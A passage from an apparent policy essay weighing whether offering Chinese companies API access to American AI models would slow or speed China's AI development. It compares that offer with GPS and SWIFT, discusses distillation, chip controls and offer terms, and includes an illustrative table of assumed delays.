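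Losing customers would hurt Chinese AI developers more than it hurt BeiDou. The Chinese state paid for the satellites, so construction continued while GPS dominated the Chinese market. Start-ups such as Zhipu and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, need sales and investors. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that limited capital and export controls on chips hold such companies back. Even Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Fewer users would also mean less feedback. Jamison argues that AI systems improve as they gain users, because developers learn from how people use them and other companies build software around them.

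Many of the likely customers could easily switch to an American model. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few companies developing AI applications train their own specialised models. A company that already pays to use a Chinese model could send the same requests to an American one with far less work than it takes to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

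But some customers would stay with Chinese models because of their price. The open-weight models are cheap enough that American companies use them too, and MacCarthy reports that they account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter. Large companies such as Alibaba can also fund AI research with profits from their other businesses.

Beijing could prevent access from affecting China's own programme by continuing to withhold approval for American models, as it did with most of Nvidia's H200 chips. It has a stronger reason to keep out the models than the chips, because the models would compete with China's best-known AI companies and answer politically sensitive questions.

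### Public money

Chan's testimony gives one reason to think Beijing might accept some dependence. He says Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, research and public services, rather than build artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people at most mental work). American models could help in all of those areas, just as GPS was good enough for some Chinese leaders in the 1980s. But he adds that China's military and security agencies want AI as well, and they could hardly rely on a model that runs in the United States.

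Most of the evidence on how Beijing responds to American policy comes from cases where the United States denied China access to technology. Chan agrees with Graylin and Rosenwasser that American restrictions sped up China's effort to make its own chips, which made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025.

Replacing denial with an offer could therefore remove one reason for public spending but slowly create another, because Chinese banks, hospitals and factories would come to depend on American models and a cut-off would do more damage each year. Neither effect is likely to be large at first. After Washington's reversals on chips and the shutdown of June 2026, a new offer would not reassure Beijing enough for it to cancel its chip programme. Beijing already treats that programme as urgent, which also leaves less room for an offer to increase spending.

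### Help with research

Using a good AI model can directly help someone build another. Researchers can have it write code, look for errors and analyse experiments. They can also train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation.

American developers say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. The Ukrainian news site Fraza says that Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, and that Chinese companies denied some of the accusations. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

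Chan told Congress that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese laboratories publish original methods that American researchers take seriously, and many of these methods are designed to get more out of scarce computing power.

Chan's later comments to VOA help explain the limit. Developers build a large model in two stages. Pretraining gives the model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. Post-training refines how it performs particular tasks, and this is where distillation, or training on another model's answers, is most useful. Chan therefore expects measures against distillation to slow the smaller updates between major models, and limits on computing power to slow the major models. API access would mainly help a rival with the updates, though a model's help with programming is useful at both stages.

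The offer's effect is only the help it would give beyond what proxies already provide. That extra help was probably small while proxies worked well, but it grows as Beijing and the American developers shut them down. Official access would also make customers easier to identify, so a developer could spot suspicious use sooner. But a company collecting training material could hide its requests among far more legitimate Chinese traffic.

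Distillation also creates dependence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with American developers' new defences. A laboratory that has relied on another model's answers has to find other training material once it loses access to them, so it may lose some of the time it gained.

### An example in months

The example below compares lost sales with faster research. Its figures are assumptions rather than estimates.

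Suppose that a Chinese developer needs 24 months at its present pace to train a model of a certain standard. Sales in China pay for 40% of its budget, and American models would take half of those sales, so it would lose 20% of its budget. American models would also speed up its research by 10%, over and above any help it already gets through proxies. If its pace is proportional to its budget, then:

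months needed = 24 / [(1 − b) × (1 + g)]

Here b is the share of the budget lost and g is the gain in research speed. The developer would work at 0.8 × 1.1, or 88%, of its present pace and would need 27.3 months, so the offer would delay it by 3.3 months.

Access does not change when a developer finishes if g, the gain in research speed, equals b / (1 − b), where b is the share of its budget it loses. A developer that loses 20% of its budget would finish at the same time with a 25% gain in research speed, and sooner with a larger gain.

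| Assumption changed | Budget | Research speed | Months needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20% | +10% | 27.3 | 3.3 later |
| Proxies already give most of the help | −20% | +3% | 29.1 | 5.1 later |
| The state replaces half the lost money | −10% | +10% | 24.2 | 0.2 later |
| The state replaces three quarters of it | −5% | +10% | 23.0 | 1.0 sooner |
| American models help much more | −20% | +30% | 23.1 | 0.9 sooner |
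| The state adds more than was lost | +10% | +10% | 19.8 | 4.2 sooner |

The fourth row also describes a large company whose Chinese AI sales pay for only a tenth of its research. Losing half of those sales would cut its research budget by 5%, but access to the models would still speed up its work. Offering access could therefore slow start-ups while helping their richest Chinese competitors.

The delay might be shorter than estimated, because the estimate assumes that pace is proportional to budget. Managers whose budgets are cut usually drop the least useful work first. If losing 20% of the budget slowed the work by only 10%, the delay would fall from 3.3 months to 0.2.

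The effect can also change direction over time. Suppose Beijing does nothing for the first year, then worries about dependence and raises the developer's budget to 10% above its original level. In the first year, the developer does work that would previously have taken 10.6 months, so at that point the offer appears to have delayed the programme. The remaining 13.4 months of work then go at 1.1 × 1.1, or 121%, of the original pace and take 11.1 months. The developer finishes after 23.1 months, almost a month sooner than without the offer.

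Galileo followed a similar course, with public money replacing the private investors whom free GPS had helped drive away.

Losing computing power probably matters more than any of the delays in the table. VOA cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later because of the new limits on data centres. The time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Zhipu's model was already late. Even so, combining API access with strict limits on chips might slow China down, and would be much more likely to than combining it with generous chip sales.

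### How AI differs from GPS and SWIFT

| | GPS | SWIFT | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does using it help to build a replacement? | No | Very little | Yes |
| Smallest practical target of a cut-off in peacetime | The whole world | One bank | One account, or one kind of request |
| How fast does the service improve? | Over decades | Slowly | Within months |
| The rival's position before it builds | China had no navigation satellites in the 1980s | Russia had no messaging network of its own in early 2014 | China has laboratories months behind the leaders |

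Engineers can't learn from a GPS receiver how to make an atomic clock that works in orbit. China's partnership in Galileo is a closer precedent for API access, since European know-how may have improved BeiDou. An API customer can learn from millions of answers, although it doesn't work alongside the developer's engineers as the Galileo partners did.

An AI developer can also control its service far more precisely than SWIFT can. It can limit how much a customer uses, block particular subjects or supply a weaker model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that governments regulate who may run queries, which queries they may run and on what scale. As with SWIFT, a promise of access is harder to believe when the provider can easily punish a single customer.

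A deliberately weakened AI service would also be hard to detect. Anyone with a receiver at a surveyed point could measure how much the United States was degrading GPS, but a company that received slightly worse code from an AI model would struggle to prove that the developer had weakened the model on purpose.

AI improves so quickly that falling behind does more harm than it does in navigation. If China stopped developing AI for two years because it had access to American models, the leading developers would pull further ahead, and many of China's best researchers might leave for other work. Beijing is therefore less likely to pause its AI programme than it was to put off BeiDou, because the risk would be larger.

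It also has much more to lose now. The research organisation Epoch AI put the gap between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware, which suggests the gap could reach nine months if measures against distillation work. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best publicly available American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Those points can't be converted into months, and a recent change in the index's method pushed Chinese models down slightly.

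In the 1980s, free access to GPS gave a poor country a reason not to start building its own system. Today China has skilled researchers, investors and famous companies that would all lobby against stopping its AI programme. Its laboratories are also close enough to the frontier to use a better model immediately. Both differences make an offer of AI access less likely to delay the rival than an offer of GPS or SWIFT.

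### Openness and restriction

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three American approaches to sharing AI. Supporters of control want to keep the technology among a few close allies. They include many national security officials and people who expect AI to become much more powerful within a few years. Supporters of diffusion, mostly businesses and people who expect slower progress, want American AI to spread before competitors take the market. A middle group would trade access for political or technical concessions.

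This argument is mostly about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Jamison wants American AI to become indispensable around the world, but accepts that the US government may deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals.

He mainly argues that export restrictions work for a while but encourage new suppliers, which then tend to survive. The supporters of diffusion whom Winter-Levy describes make the same point about American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects the restrictions of June 2026 to push some countries towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

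This argument is much weaker for China. Chinese suppliers already exist, and the state would probably support them whatever Washington offered. Supporters of restriction can therefore argue that access would help an existing competitor rather than prevent one from emerging. They also worry about misuse. MacCarthy writes that American officials restricted models partly because they suspected that Chinese users would use them against American infrastructure.

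Supporters of openness can answer that Chinese models are only months behind, so a ban delays such attacks by months at best. That delay matters more if AI is improving very fast, which helps explain why people who expect rapid progress tend to favour control. Supporters of openness can also point out that a ban pushes Chinese users towards proxies, where American developers can't see who they are.

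The two sides partly agree on chips. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. Because a chip can run any model, buying American chips had not made them users of American models, as some supporters of chip sales had hoped it would. API access at least gets customers using an American model, and the supplier can end that access. A government that wanted China to depend on American technology would therefore have better reason to offer API access than chips.

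### Terms that would change the result

Washington could limit the offer to companies that use AI and exclude those that develop it. Chinese developers would still lose business from hospitals, factories and software companies but would get no help with research. In the example, a developer that lost 20% of its budget this way would need 30 months instead of 24. Some of the models' answers would still leak, because a permitted customer could pass them on to a laboratory.

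Beijing would also understand the purpose of such an offer. It has most reason to refuse the terms that would delay Chinese developers most, and it can do so by approving no American models. It would be more willing to accept terms that give its own researchers access, but those terms are the most likely to speed up their work.

A guarantee of several years' service would make customers more willing to rely on American models. The guarantee would have to be credible, because an offer that was soon withdrawn could leave Washington worse off than making no offer. Suppose that, in the example, Washington ended access after one year, the developer regained its Chinese customers, and an alarmed government raised the developer's budget to 20% above the original level. The developer would then finish after 23.2 months, 0.8 months sooner than without the offer.

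Mutual dependence might support a guarantee of access better than a written promise would. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, so China could in theory answer a cut-off with one of its own. At present that wouldn't be effective, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. This may change. In July 2026, The News International relayed a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). If the best Chinese models became available only through an API, each country could withhold something from the other.

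Chinese customers would also need some protection for their data, because every request would travel to a server in the United States. The Chinese authorities have cited the risk of surveillance as a reason to remove Anthropic's models. An American developer could promise not to store or read requests, but this would make it harder to detect distillation or military use.

Washington would certainly exclude military use, but would struggle to enforce this. A developer can check who owns an account and look for suspicious requests, but it can't see what a customer later does with an answer. The exclusion would also limit how much an offer could delay China's own programme. The People's Liberation Army would still need a model that the United States could not switch off, so the state would have to keep at least one advanced programme going. Civilians could later use what that programme produced,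 as they now use GLONASS and BeiDou.
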